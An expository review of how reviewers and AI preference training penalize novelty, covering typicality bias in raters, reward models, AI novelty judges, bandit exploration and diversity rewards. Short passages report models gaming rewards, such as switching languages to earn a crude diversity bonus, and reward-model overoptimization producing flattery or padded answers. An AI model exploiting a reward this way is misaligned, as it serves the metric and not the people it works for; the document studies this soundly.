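Reviewers' ordinary scores are hard to check, because a 7 for impact isn't a prediction of any specific outcome. Wu (2023), in *Risk and Reward in Peer Review*, describes an alternative that can be checked, building on Franzoni and Stephan's proposal to separate a result's value from its probability. Reviewers forecast whether a project will reach a specific outcome and how much impact it will have. At a set date, someone compares the forecasts with what happened, so the funder can see whether reviewers were too pessimistic about novel projects, and by how much.

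In the fall of 2023, experts tried this on five life science proposals. Each proposal had two milestones, and the experts made three forecasts about each milestone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress*. The Metaculus forecasting platform also put 30 questions to the public. The exercise could show whether reviewers can make such forecasts, but ten milestones are far too few to measure a bias. If reviewers correctly gave each milestone a 10% chance, two or more of the ten would still succeed 26% of the time, making the reviewers look too pessimistic. With 100 milestones, a true success rate of 20% would usually stand out clearly from a forecast of 10%.

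Wu hopes that scoring will also make reviewers more accurate, but the incentive could be weak. A common scoring rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a project's true chance is 20%, a reviewer who says 20% will lose 0.16 points on average and one who says 10% will lose 0.17. Over a handful of proposals, luck would affect reviewers' scores much more than that difference.

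The Federation of American Scientists (2024) suggests that the NSF or NIH could add such forecasts to some review panels as an experiment, without letting them affect decisions. That would be cheap, but the panels would still fund only some of the proposals. A project funded despite a 10% forecast probably has some other strength, so funded projects might succeed more often than forecast even if the forecasts were accurate for proposals as a whole.

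The only way to solve this is to fund some rejected proposals. A funder could set aside a small part of its budget, draw proposals at random from those it would otherwise reject, and compare how the novel and familiar ones do. Major funders seem reluctant to explain to politicians why they paid for work their own panels had turned down, but several already do something similar. Franzoni and Veugelers report that the Swiss National Science Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the British Academy use partial lotteries, in which a random draw decides between proposals that are tied or that have all passed a quality bar. According to the Institute for Progress, a British government unit that studies science funding has also produced evidence on partly random awards.

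A lottery among borderline proposals shows what happens to ideas close to the funding cutoff, which the ordinary outcome test doesn't. If the panel considers all the proposals in the draw equally good and the novel winners do better than the familiar ones, the panel undervalued novelty. A funder may also lose little by drawing lots among acceptable proposals. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews randomized experiments on peer review and concludes that reviewers are better at filtering out poor work than at ranking acceptable work. But a borderline lottery can't show whether reviewers were right about the strangest proposals, which may never get near the cutoff.

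Funders could use lotteries to measure average results much more easily than breakthroughs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the rate of big hits that Wang and colleagues found (about 1.4% versus 1%), a funder would need about 11,600 novel grants and as many familiar ones. The NIH reviewed nearly 38,000 applications for its standard grants in 2021 and funded only a fraction of them.

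Azoulay proposes four other randomized experiments for the NIH. In two, the NIH would give some scientists longer grants or excuse them from annual progress reports. In a third, it would tell scientists early on that their renewal applications must not include preliminary data, which might free them to plan something bolder. In the fourth, some panels would use a voting system that records how strongly each reviewer feels. These experiments would show how to get more risk taking, but not whether the NIH should want more, unless someone also tracked how the funded research turned out. Azoulay also asks the NIH for its records of unfunded applications. That would cost less than any of the experiments and would show how many of the scientists who lost their grants had applied to renew them.

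For short projects, researchers could adapt Si and colleagues' method to test the effect of novelty itself. They would take ideas from a single source, have reviewers rate them, and choose some of the most novel and some of the least novel, regardless of overall score. Other researchers would then carry out all of the chosen ideas. The gap between the two groups' scores beforehand would measure the novelty penalty, and the gap between their scores afterward would show how large a discount was warranted. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, 43 projects and their reviews cost roughly $125,000 before computing costs, much less than the average NIH research project grant of over $580,000. Si and colleagues suggest that AI agents could eventually do the experiments, which would make it practical to test hundreds of ideas. But many of the ideas that grant panels argue about would take years to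 try out, compared with a few weeks for a prompting method.

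## How a preference for the familiar enters AI systems trained on ratings

When developers train an AI system on people's ratings, the raters' preferences shape everything the system writes afterwards, whereas a grant panel's scores affect only the proposals it reviews. Even a slight preference for familiar text among raters can therefore have a large effect.

### From comparisons to a reward model

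A language model starts as a base model, trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. It can therefore assign a probability to any piece of writing, and it gives conventional writing a higher probability. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers so that it follows instructions, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

Ratings come in after that. People see two answers to the same request and say which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate new outputs. It gives every answer a number, r, and the gap between two numbers predicts how raters would choose:

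chance that raters prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the numbers are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's is higher by 1, it is 73%.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the language model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Training therefore tries to maximize

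average reward − β × distance from the starting model

where β sets how strong the penalty is. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons directly, but they aim at the same result.

The reward model learns which answers people chose, whatever their reasons. If raters tend to choose longer answers, the language model learns to write longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) argues that standard training magnifies subtle quirks like this in the data.

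### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that one of these quirks is typicality bias, a preference among raters for familiar text at equal quality. They cite psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and found easily read text more truthful. They write a rating as

rating = true quality + α × log(probability of the text under a base model) + noise

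If α is zero, familiarity makes no difference. If it is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher rating.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, with 95% intervals of roughly 0.43 to 0.71 and 0.51 to 0.79. At these values, an answer that is one standard deviation more typical than the other gets the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time.

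In four other datasets, raters preferred the more typical answer in 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the answers in those pairs could also differ in correctness. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 did the rating instead of people.

### How a slight preference takes over

Mathematicians know what the training described above would produce if it worked perfectly. Each answer's final probability is proportional to

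(base probability) × e^(rating/β)

Zhang and colleagues put their formula for the rating into this expression. The noise cancels, because they assume it is the same for every answer to a given request. Since e^(α × log p/β) is just p^(α/β), the final probability is proportional to

(base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

If α is positive, the first exponent is larger than 1. Raising probabilities to such a power and rescaling them to add up to 100% increases the largest and reduces the combined share of the others.

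Suppose a base model gives three equally good one-word answers to a question 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The table shows how training changes these percentages if α is 0.57.

| Strength of the penalty, β | Exponent | Most typical answer | Second answer | Least typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (no typicality bias) | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 59.3% | 26.6% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 67.8% | 22.7% | 9.5% |
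| 0.1 | 6.7 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

Raters with this bias would choose the most typical answer over the least typical one only 63% of the time. In the last row, the trained model gives the most typical answer more than 400 times as often as the least typical one. Roughly the same thing happens when people ask chatbots to name a US state. Zhang and colleagues found that models kept answering California and Texas.

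For longer texts, the measured bias has a weaker effect than the formula suggests, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, while the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For one-word answers the two are about the same. Suppose that half of a base model's stories are conventional and half unusual, that each is 200 tokens long, and that an unusual story's log-probability is lower by 0.2 per token, or 40 in total. If raters respond to the average, training with β = 0.1 raises the share of conventional stories from 50% to 76%. If they respond to the total, unusual stories disappear. The HelpSteer estimate supports only the smaller effect, the rise to 76%.

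Training can also narrow a model's output when raters have no typicality bias. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites a finding that this kind of training can amplify the dominant preference. For example, if 60% of raters prefer one of two equally typical jokes, a model trained with β = 0.1 will tell that joke 98% of the time.

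### Bias or sound discounting

A positive α is a bias only if the typical answers were no better than the others. Matching answers on correctness doesn't establish this, because HelpSteer scores each answer on five attributes, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), and two equally correct answers can still differ on the other four. A correct answer that rambles is less helpful and probably less typical too. Raters who cared only about clarity could therefore produce a positive α, and the discount on unusual text would be warranted. Clarity also matters in judging research ideas. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), it counted for at least as much as originality in scientists' overall ratings.

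The correctness ratings may also be faulty, which could make α too high or too low. If the ratings are too coarse to reflect small mistakes, and unusual answers contain more such mistakes, α will be too high. But if raters overestimate the accuracy of fluent text, a typical answer will on average be less correct than an unusual one with the same rating. The typical answer should then be less helpful, so α will understate the bias.

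In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried, with little success, to separate quality from typicality by producing stories that were less predictable but just as good. Asking a small model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Adding more randomness to its word choices did, but it also produced stories that contradicted themselves. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries. They read eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of the pairs. The sample is small and extreme, since they had chosen half the pairs for their wide gaps in predictability. Still, it shows that a rater may be right to mark down unpredictable text from a weak model.

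Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, offer a way to measure how much of the lost variety was worth keeping. They had different versions of a model answer each question 16 times, then compared the variety among all the answers with the variety among the correct ones. On a programming test, only 38% of the loss remained when they counted correct answers alone. Most of what training removed there was variety among wrong programs, which is like a warranted discount. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the narrowing was excess.

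Stories have no correct answer, so the same check isn't possible for them. Training reduced the number of effectively different stories per prompt from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Each story may be better even though the set as a whole is worse. A rater comparing two stories can't take into account how many times the model has already written the same one, just as a panel scoring proposals one at a time can't see the rest of the portfolio.

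Even if typicality is a sound guide to quality, this kind of training counts it twice when raters favor typical answers. The formula for the trained model has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model's probabilities as the starting belief. Those probabilities already favor typical answers, and the ratings then favor them again. In the same way, a base rate can be counted twice when reviewers and program officers both discount a proposal.

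### Other reasons why models sound alike

Models often lose much of the variety in their output before any ratings are involved. Karouzos and colleagues followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. One version learned to reason step by step by imitating text from two other AI models. This supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety, and the preference stage removed only 4 percentage points more. A general assistant trained on more varied examples lost 38% in fine-tuning and another 23 points at the preference stage. Human taste can't fully explain even that later loss, because GPT models had judged some of the preference pairs.

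Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also blame supervised fine-tuning. They asked models of different sizes for stories that begin "Once upon a time" and compared features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. Larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but the pattern reversed among models that had been trained further. In the researchers' own training runs, variety fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose. Their explanation is that the examples are narrow and larger models copy them more closely.

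Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, seem to contradict this, because in their experiments more training examples brought models closer to human levels of variety. They divided the rate at which two answers from a model match by the rate at which two different people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four models were too uniform at the start, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples of real people's answers, all four were within 10% of the human level.

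On programming problems, two of the four models initially wrote programs that varied more than those of human programmers, with a ratio as low as 0.74. Fine-tuning made the models' programs more alike.

The two studies are compatible if fine-tuning mainly reproduces however much variety its examples contain. Skobelev and colleagues show that uniformity isn't inevitable, but they don't test typicality bias, because their models learned from people's answers, not from ratings. They note that more preference data doesn't remove distortions built into preference training. If raters are biased, a model trained on more of their ratings only reproduces the bias more accurately, whereas more examples do correct a model that has copied people badly.

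### Whether AI judges acquire the same taste

Developers increasingly use AI models to rate other models' outputs. If training on ratings made these judges favor predictable text, each generation could pass that preference on to the next and strengthen it. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of small models, using versions saved at each stage of training. Each version wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

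After training, the models wrote more predictable stories. Surprise per token, measured by a base model from the other family, fell by 7% to 9% in one family and about 25% in the other. The models' judgments of which story was better hardly changed. In the main estimates, no trained version became even 1 percentage point more likely to choose the more predictable story, though the data don't rule out a shift of up to about 5 points on pairs that differed greatly in predictability.

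This is mildly reassuring about feedback loops, but it provides little evidence about typicality bias in people. The judges were ordinary language models answering a question, not reward models trained on human comparisons. The experiment also used only ten prompts, and each pair contained stories from two stages of training, so a preference for predictable stories could be hard to distinguish from a preference for stories from the later stage.

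Asking the judges which text was more creative caused a more obvious problem. The researchers checked each judge by pairing stories with copies whose words were in random order. Both base models usually chose the real story as more creative, but none of the trained versions did so reliably. One chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. All of them passed when asked which text was better. An automated search that used the 87% judge to reward creativity would have a negative excess penalty, because it would reward worthless novelty.

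### How AI judges rate novelty

Many systems that generate research ideas use a language model to score their novelty. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) compared six leading models with human experts on 1,381 machine-learning ideas, rated from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The models' scores clustered at 3 and 4, and five of the six never correctly identified an idea the experts had rated 1 or 5. Yet their written explanations included about 60% to 80% of the points the experts had made about what was new and what was already known.

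Schopf and colleagues call this a bias toward "medium novelty", but the shrinkage rule would also keep a judge with noisy impressions near the middle, and the models' scores were off by only about one point on average. The study's main measure weights all five ratings equally, so it heavily penalizes a judge that avoids the extremes. Some evidence suggests that the models were too cautious. A simple classifier that used other models' internal activity identified extreme ideas more often, though it was still wrong most of the time. Whatever the cause, scores that are nearly all 3 or 4 are of little use for finding the most novel idea in a hundred.

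The wording of a prompt can affect an AI judge's verdict on novelty more than the ideas themselves do. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues paired ideas from highly rated conference papers, whose reviewers had praised their originality, with ideas that an older AI model had produced in a single attempt. They asked six AI judges which idea in each pair was novel. One version of the prompt included a sentence saying that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not. The sentence did not indicate which idea the reviewers had found novel, but removing it lowered the accuracy of one judge, GPT-5.4, by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs.

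The researchers assumed that the human idea was always the more novel one. To check this, they asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing the source of each idea, including 25 pairs that their strongest judge had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea every time. In Si and colleagues' experiment, reviewers at first rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, but that study didn't restrict the human ideas to highly rated papers.

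Prompt wording also affects comparisons between systems. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger model with ideas from a weaker one, changing only the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and shifted the stronger model's share of wins by as much as 29 points. If a developer reports that a new system has more novel ideas, the difference may therefore come from the prompt.

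More reasoning time made little difference to accuracy, and giving the judges related papers helped only some of them. In one case the papers made the judgment worse. A judge had agreed with the human reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel, but after reading papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Yet many researchers define a novel idea as an unusual combination of existing ingredients.

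## When correcting ratings for novelty would improve a search

A preference-steered search looks for new artifacts, such as images, stories or research ideas, and uses human ratings to choose which ones to keep. A generator, often a language model, produces a batch of candidates. People compare some of them in pairs, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and use it to score the rest. The search keeps the best-scoring candidates, produces variations on them and repeats the loop. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes a similar loop for chatbots, in which developers train the language model towards high-scoring answers instead of varying the best candidates.

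Because each round builds on the survivors of the last, a small novelty penalty compounds. Suppose half of the first batch is novel, novel candidates survive 80% as often as familiar ones, and variations are as novel as their parents. The novel share falls to 44% after one round and 10% after ten. A grant panel that applied the same penalty would fund too few novel proposals each year, but the effect would not compound, because scientists would keep submitting new ones.

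### The size of the correction

The simplest remedy is to add points to every novel candidate's rating. Suppose raters give familiar candidates 6 on average and novel ones 4, but tests of the candidates' performance show that the averages should be 6 and 5. The novelty penalty is 2 and the warranted discount is 1, so the excess penalty is 1. Adding 1 point corrects the novel candidates' average to 5. Adding 2 would make them look as good as the familiar ones, overrating them by 1 point on average.

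The extra point makes the search much worse. Suppose that true values in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that raters make no other mistakes, and that the search keeps every candidate with a corrected rating of at least 7. It then keeps 159 of every 1,000 familiar candidates, and these are worth 7.5 on average. The table shows the results for 1,000 novel candidates.

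| Points added to novel ratings | Novel candidates kept | Their average true value | Kept but worth less than 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 23 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 159 | 6.5 | 136 |

Without a correction, the search keeps only one of the 23 novel candidates worth at least 7. Adding 2 points to the rating of each novel candidate lets it keep all 23, but six out of seven of the novel candidates it then keeps are poor. If the search can keep only a limited number of candidates, these poor ones also displace better familiar ones.

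Mistakes in the correction do even more harm when developers train a generator on the ratings. Adding b points to the ratings of novel answers multiplies their odds against familiar ones by e^(b/β), by the formula in the previous section. One point too many multiplies those odds by about 7 if β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. A developer who corrects for typicality bias therefore needs to know how much of the measured preference for typical text reflects real quality.

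Under the same formula, a fixed bonus multiplies the odds of every novel answer by the same factor, so their odds relative to each other don't change. More novel candidates survive, but their ranking among themselves stays the same. A fixed bonus is enough if raters rank novel candidates well but score them all too low, as in the table.

Suppose instead that the raters' errors on novel candidates have a standard deviation of 2. Adding the correct 1 point to their ratings lets through 186 of every 1,000, with an average true value of 5.6, barely above the average of 5 for all novel candidates. Most of them pass because errors raised their ratings. Shrinkage would prevent this, but it would also reject almost all novel candidates, because a candidate would need a corrected rating of 15 for its best estimate to reach 7. More ratings would help more than a larger bonus. Averaging sixteen independent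 ratings per candidate would reduce the standard deviation of the error to 0.5, and about 13 in 1,000 would then have a best estimate of at least 7.

Judging by Si and colleagues' experiment, research ideas may often be in this position. The right correction there would have been to subtract points from the AI ideas.

### When to favor an uncertain option

A correction for novelty offsets a known error in the ratings, and it applies to every novel candidate for as long as raters make that error. A bonus for uncertainty instead helps the search collect information. It goes to any option with little evidence about it, familiar or novel, and shrinks as evidence comes in. An odd style of image that 10,000 people have already rated may need the correction but not the bonus.

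Researchers study uncertainty bonuses with bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and must choose which to play next. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty: consider every situation that fits the data so far, and act as if the most favorable one were true. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned this into a simple rule for payouts between 0 and 1. The gambler plays the machine with the highest value of

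average payout so far + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where n is the total number of plays and nⱼ is the number of plays of that machine. They proved that the expected loss from not always playing the best machine grows only with the logarithm of n, and earlier work had shown that no rule can do fundamentally better. By contrast, a gambler who forever plays a random machine on a fixed share of turns has losses that grow in proportion to n.

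The bonus for a neglected machine rises slowly because n keeps growing while nⱼ does not. The gambler therefore eventually returns to a machine that started with a run of bad luck, which counteracts the hot stove effect.

Optimism works because the gambler sees the result of each play and can correct mistakes. Someone with only a fixed set of past results can't correct them that way. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show that the sound approach in that case is to replace the bonus with a penalty of the same form, which guards against picking an option whose few results were lucky.

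In this example, single tests of a familiar option and a novel one vary with a standard deviation of 2. Each option's pessimistic value is its average result minus one standard error (the typical error of that average), and its optimistic value is the average plus one standard error.

| Option | Tests so far | Average result | Standard error | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
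| Familiar | 100 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Novel | 4 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

A pessimist chooses the familiar option and an optimist the novel one. Trying the novel option is sensible if a company will use its choice 1,000 times and can observe each result. If the novel option is really worth 5 and the next tests average 5, its optimistic value drops below 6.2 after seven more tests, and the company switches back, having lost about 7 points. If the novel option is really worth 7, the company gains about 1,000 points.

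Now suppose the company must choose once and will never see the results. Choosing the novel option could gain or lose 1,000 points. With only these two options, the case for pessimism is weak, but it is much stronger if the novel option has the highest average of twenty, each tested four times. Even if all twenty were worth only 5, the luckiest would average about 6.9, so an average of 6.5 is no reason to think the winner is worth more than 5.

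Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. Guaranteeing a nearly optimal choice without pessimism may require informative data about every option. Jin and colleagues show that with pessimism, the possible loss depends on how well the data cover the best option, however little they contain about the others.

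*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules all have nearly the best possible worst-case guarantee for bandit problems with fixed data, so pessimism has no special advantage in the worst case. In particular cases, pessimism does well if at least one well-tested option is good, while optimism does better if all the well-tested options are bad. When chance determines which five of ten options have plenty of data, the pessimistic rule has the better guarantee more than 99% of the time. When one of two options is well tested, the proven minimum is only 50%.

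Pessimism therefore relies on the data already containing something good. A company with many working designs can reasonably expect that, but researchers studying a disease that no known treatment helps have little reason to.

All these results concern random error, which averages out, unlike a bias that raters share. The case for optimism therefore depends on feedback about outcomes, which a search that collects only opinions lacks.

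### Bonuses that miss the unfamiliar

Developers can be optimistic or pessimistic about uncertain rewards when they train language models on ratings. When the set of comparisons is fixed, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward, large enough that the result is unlikely to exceed the true reward. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds a bonus for uncertainty instead, because its method collects a new comparison in every round. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) uses one method that is optimistic when new comparisons keep arriving and pessimistic when they don't.

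But a bonus doesn't always encourage exploration. Li, Oh and Li examined a popular kind that pushes the reward model to give high scores to the answers the best language model would write. Because training penalizes moving away from the starting model, those are mostly answers the starting model already produced often. They prove that the bonus doesn't change the trained model under the usual form of the penalty. Under several related forms, it favors familiar answers. Their own version gives a bigger boost to answers the starting model rarely produces, and it generally performed better in their experiments.

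Any method based on ratings has trouble finding rare answers. An answer that a model gives once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, and if it doesn't appear, there is no rating to correct.

For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers, identified earlier work that had probably inspired each one, and asked nine AI models to propose a research idea from the same earlier work. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Some of this gap may come from selection, because the human ideas had all survived to publication and the models' ideas were unfiltered. A bonus for unusual combinations of keywords could widen the gap, because it might reward the kind of idea that models already produce too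 often.

### The argument for keeping a penalty

A reward model learns from outputs that people have compared, so its scores are least reliable for outputs unlike those. A search will therefore favor novel candidates that the model has overrated. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it gets worse with every round because the search produces variations on the previous round's winners. Even in a single round with 1,000 equally good candidates, the highest-scoring one will on average be overrated by 3.2 times the typical error.

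*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier experiments observed this in language models. As training continued, the reward model's scores kept rising, but a stronger model's ratings of the same answers did not keep pace. Models trained this way may flatter users or write overly long answers.

They recommend replacing the single score with a range of plausible scores. Suppose that an adversary may shift these scores downward but pays a cost, set by β, for moving away from what the evidence supports. If the plausible scores follow a bell curve, the worst the adversary can do is to reduce the reward to

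average score − variance / (2β)

The optimistic version has a plus sign instead. Suppose β is 1 and a familiar candidate and a novel one both score 6, with variances of 1 and 4. The pessimistic rewards are 5.5 and 4, so the familiar candidate ranks higher. The optimistic rewards are 6.5 and 8, so the novel one ranks higher.

A developer can apply this penalty and also correct for raters who penalize novelty too heavily. If raters mark novel candidates down by an average of 1 point too many, the novel candidate's score should first rise to 7 to correct that error, then fall to 5 because of its uncertainty. The deduction protects against exploitation, and it should be smaller if the developer has already shrunk the scores.

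Developers often estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and checking how much they disagree. If eight out of ten give a suspicious answer 8 and the other two give it 2, the average is 6.8. The formula reduces this to 3.6 with β at 1 and to 0.4 with β at 0.5. The second result is lower than any of the ten models' scores because the scores don't follow a bell curve. Hahami and colleagues also warn that with only five models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

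Disagreement between the models reveals only errors that they don't share. If all ten learned from raters who dislike unfamiliar text, or from raters who can't recognize a clever but false argument, they may agree on the wrong score. A penalty for uncertainty therefore can't replace measuring the excess.

### What happens when training rewards variety

Since 2025, several research groups have added a reward for variety to preference training. Most reward diversity, meaning how much a model's answers to the same request differ from each other. Diverse answers aren't necessarily novel, because ten very different stories can all be clichés. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) is an exception that gives separate weights to novelty, surprise, diversity and quality.

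Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplied each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differed from it in meaning. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two differs from only two of the other three. A quality score of 6 then drops to 4, which ranks below an original joke that keeps its score of 5. A worthless joke still scores near zero, however different it is.

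They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on 10,000 requests and compared their method with others. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers.

| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.9% | 5.3 |
| Reward for quality only | 48.7% | 2.1 |
| Preference for the most diverse good answer | 43.5% | 4.3 |
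| Quality multiplied by diversity | 55.2% | 5.5 |

Rewarding diversity improved quality here, perhaps because the model explored more during training. The method in the third row, from *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), trains the model to imitate the most unusual answer above a quality threshold. It kept much of the variety but scored about 5 points lower on quality than training on quality alone.

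The mathematics results are more convincing because a program checked the answers. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on quality and diversity solved 26.9% of competition problems on the first try, compared with 23.4% after training on correctness alone. With 128 tries, the figures were 61% and 53%.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured diversity. When they rewarded unusual sequences of words instead of different meanings, first-try accuracy fell to 22.5%. The model had learned to earn the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. A search can exploit a bonus based on a crude measure of novelty in the same way.

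*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a training method that rewards diversity only in answers that pass a quality threshold, which is based on the original model's answers to the same request. During training, the model answers each request in six numbered roles, and an answer gets a larger reward the more it differs from the most similar of the other five. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, more than twice as many as before training.

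For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the average score on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. But two of the tests account for more than four-fifths of that gain, and when the model could reason before answering, the average rose by only 1 point. Results on open-ended tasks, each with its own quality scale, were mixed.

| Task | Diversity before and after | Quality before and after |
|---|---|---|
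| Research hypotheses | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| Ideas for a future paper | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
| Creative requests | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Creative requests, with reasoning | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |

The average research hypothesis got slightly worse while the set became much more varied. That can be a good trade for someone who will test several hypotheses and keep the best.

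The threshold seems to matter. When the researchers rewarded only diversity, the answers were the most varied, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its numbered roles. When they added a diversity bonus to the quality score, a small bonus had little effect and larger ones reduced accuracy. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that adding the two scores worked almost as well as multiplying them, but they had first put the scores on the same scale.

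A threshold doesn't remove an excess penalty, though. If raters mark novel answers down by 1 point too many, a threshold of 5 admits familiar answers worth 5 but requires novel ones to be worth 6.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) rewards a group of answers for differing from one another. It reports answers with more varied meanings and no loss of quality on tasks that include summaries and stories. These experiments show that developers can often recover variety with little loss of measured quality, at least in open models well behind today's strongest systems. None of them measured an excess penalty on novelty. They scored answers with reward models, AI judges and automatic tests, so they can't show whether the additional answers were good in practice, except in mathematics and similar tasks.

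Some methods avoid the need for a bonus. Springer and colleagues had a model write a few labels, such as the topic and setting, before each text. Later training changed how the model wrote a text from its labels but not how it chose the labels. The model lost about a sixth as much variety as it did with standard fine-tuning. Developers should check that a model lacks variety before trying to correct it, since Skobelev and colleagues found that some models already wrote more varied programs than people did.

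### Letting novel candidates compete with each other

A search can also protect novelty by changing which candidates compete. The MAP-Elites algorithm divides possible candidates into niches and keeps the best one in each, so a novel candidate has to beat only the others in its niche. If raters mark down everything in a niche by 2 points, the ranking within that niche stays the same, so nobody needs to know how much of the penalty is excess. However, the search also spends effort on niches that have no good candidates.

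Someone still has to decide which differences define a niche. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) learned these differences from people's judgments in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, then used them to run MAP-Elites. The solutions were more varied by human standards than when an algorithm chose the differences from the data alone. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) applied a similar idea to images. In a blind study, users preferred its images to the best of several from an ordinary image generator and found them more varied. However, most of the feedback for these images came from a model of human judgments, so any bias in that model would carry over.

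Niches don't fix noisy ratings. If raters can't tell good novel ideas from bad ones, the search will keep the candidate with the luckiest rating in each novel niche.

### A rule for deciding

Whether to correct the ratings depends on whether the search can test outcomes, how many resources a failed test uses, and whether anyone has measured the excess penalty.

| Can the search test outcomes? | Cost of a failure | Excess measured? | What to do |
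|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | No | Leave the ratings alone, add a bonus for uncertainty and use the tests to measure the excess |
| Yes | Low | Yes | Add the measured excess and a bonus for uncertainty |
| Yes | High | Yes | Add the measured excess but no bonus for uncertainty, and start with cheaper partial tests |
| Yes | High | No | Leave the ratings alone and look for a cheaper test |
| No | Any | Yes, on similar candidates | Add the measured excess, then subtract a penalty for uncertainty |
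| No | Any | No | Keep the penalty, and use niches if users need variety |

The high-cost rows follow from Weitzman's rule, because an expensive test removes most of the value of a wide spread of possible outcomes. If the measured excess is negative, adding it lowers the ratings of novel candidates.

To measure the excess, the developers need to test a moderate number of novel and familiar candidates, picked at random regardless of their ratings. If results vary with a standard deviation of 2, testing 32 candidates of each kind estimates the warranted discount to within about 1 point, and testing 128 of each narrows that to about half a point. If the excess is 1 point, the smaller test could not reliably distinguish it from zero.

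The developers also need to repeat the measurement as the search continues. After ten rounds, the novel candidates may be far stranger than those in the original test, and the raters may misjudge them by a different amount or in the opposite direction.
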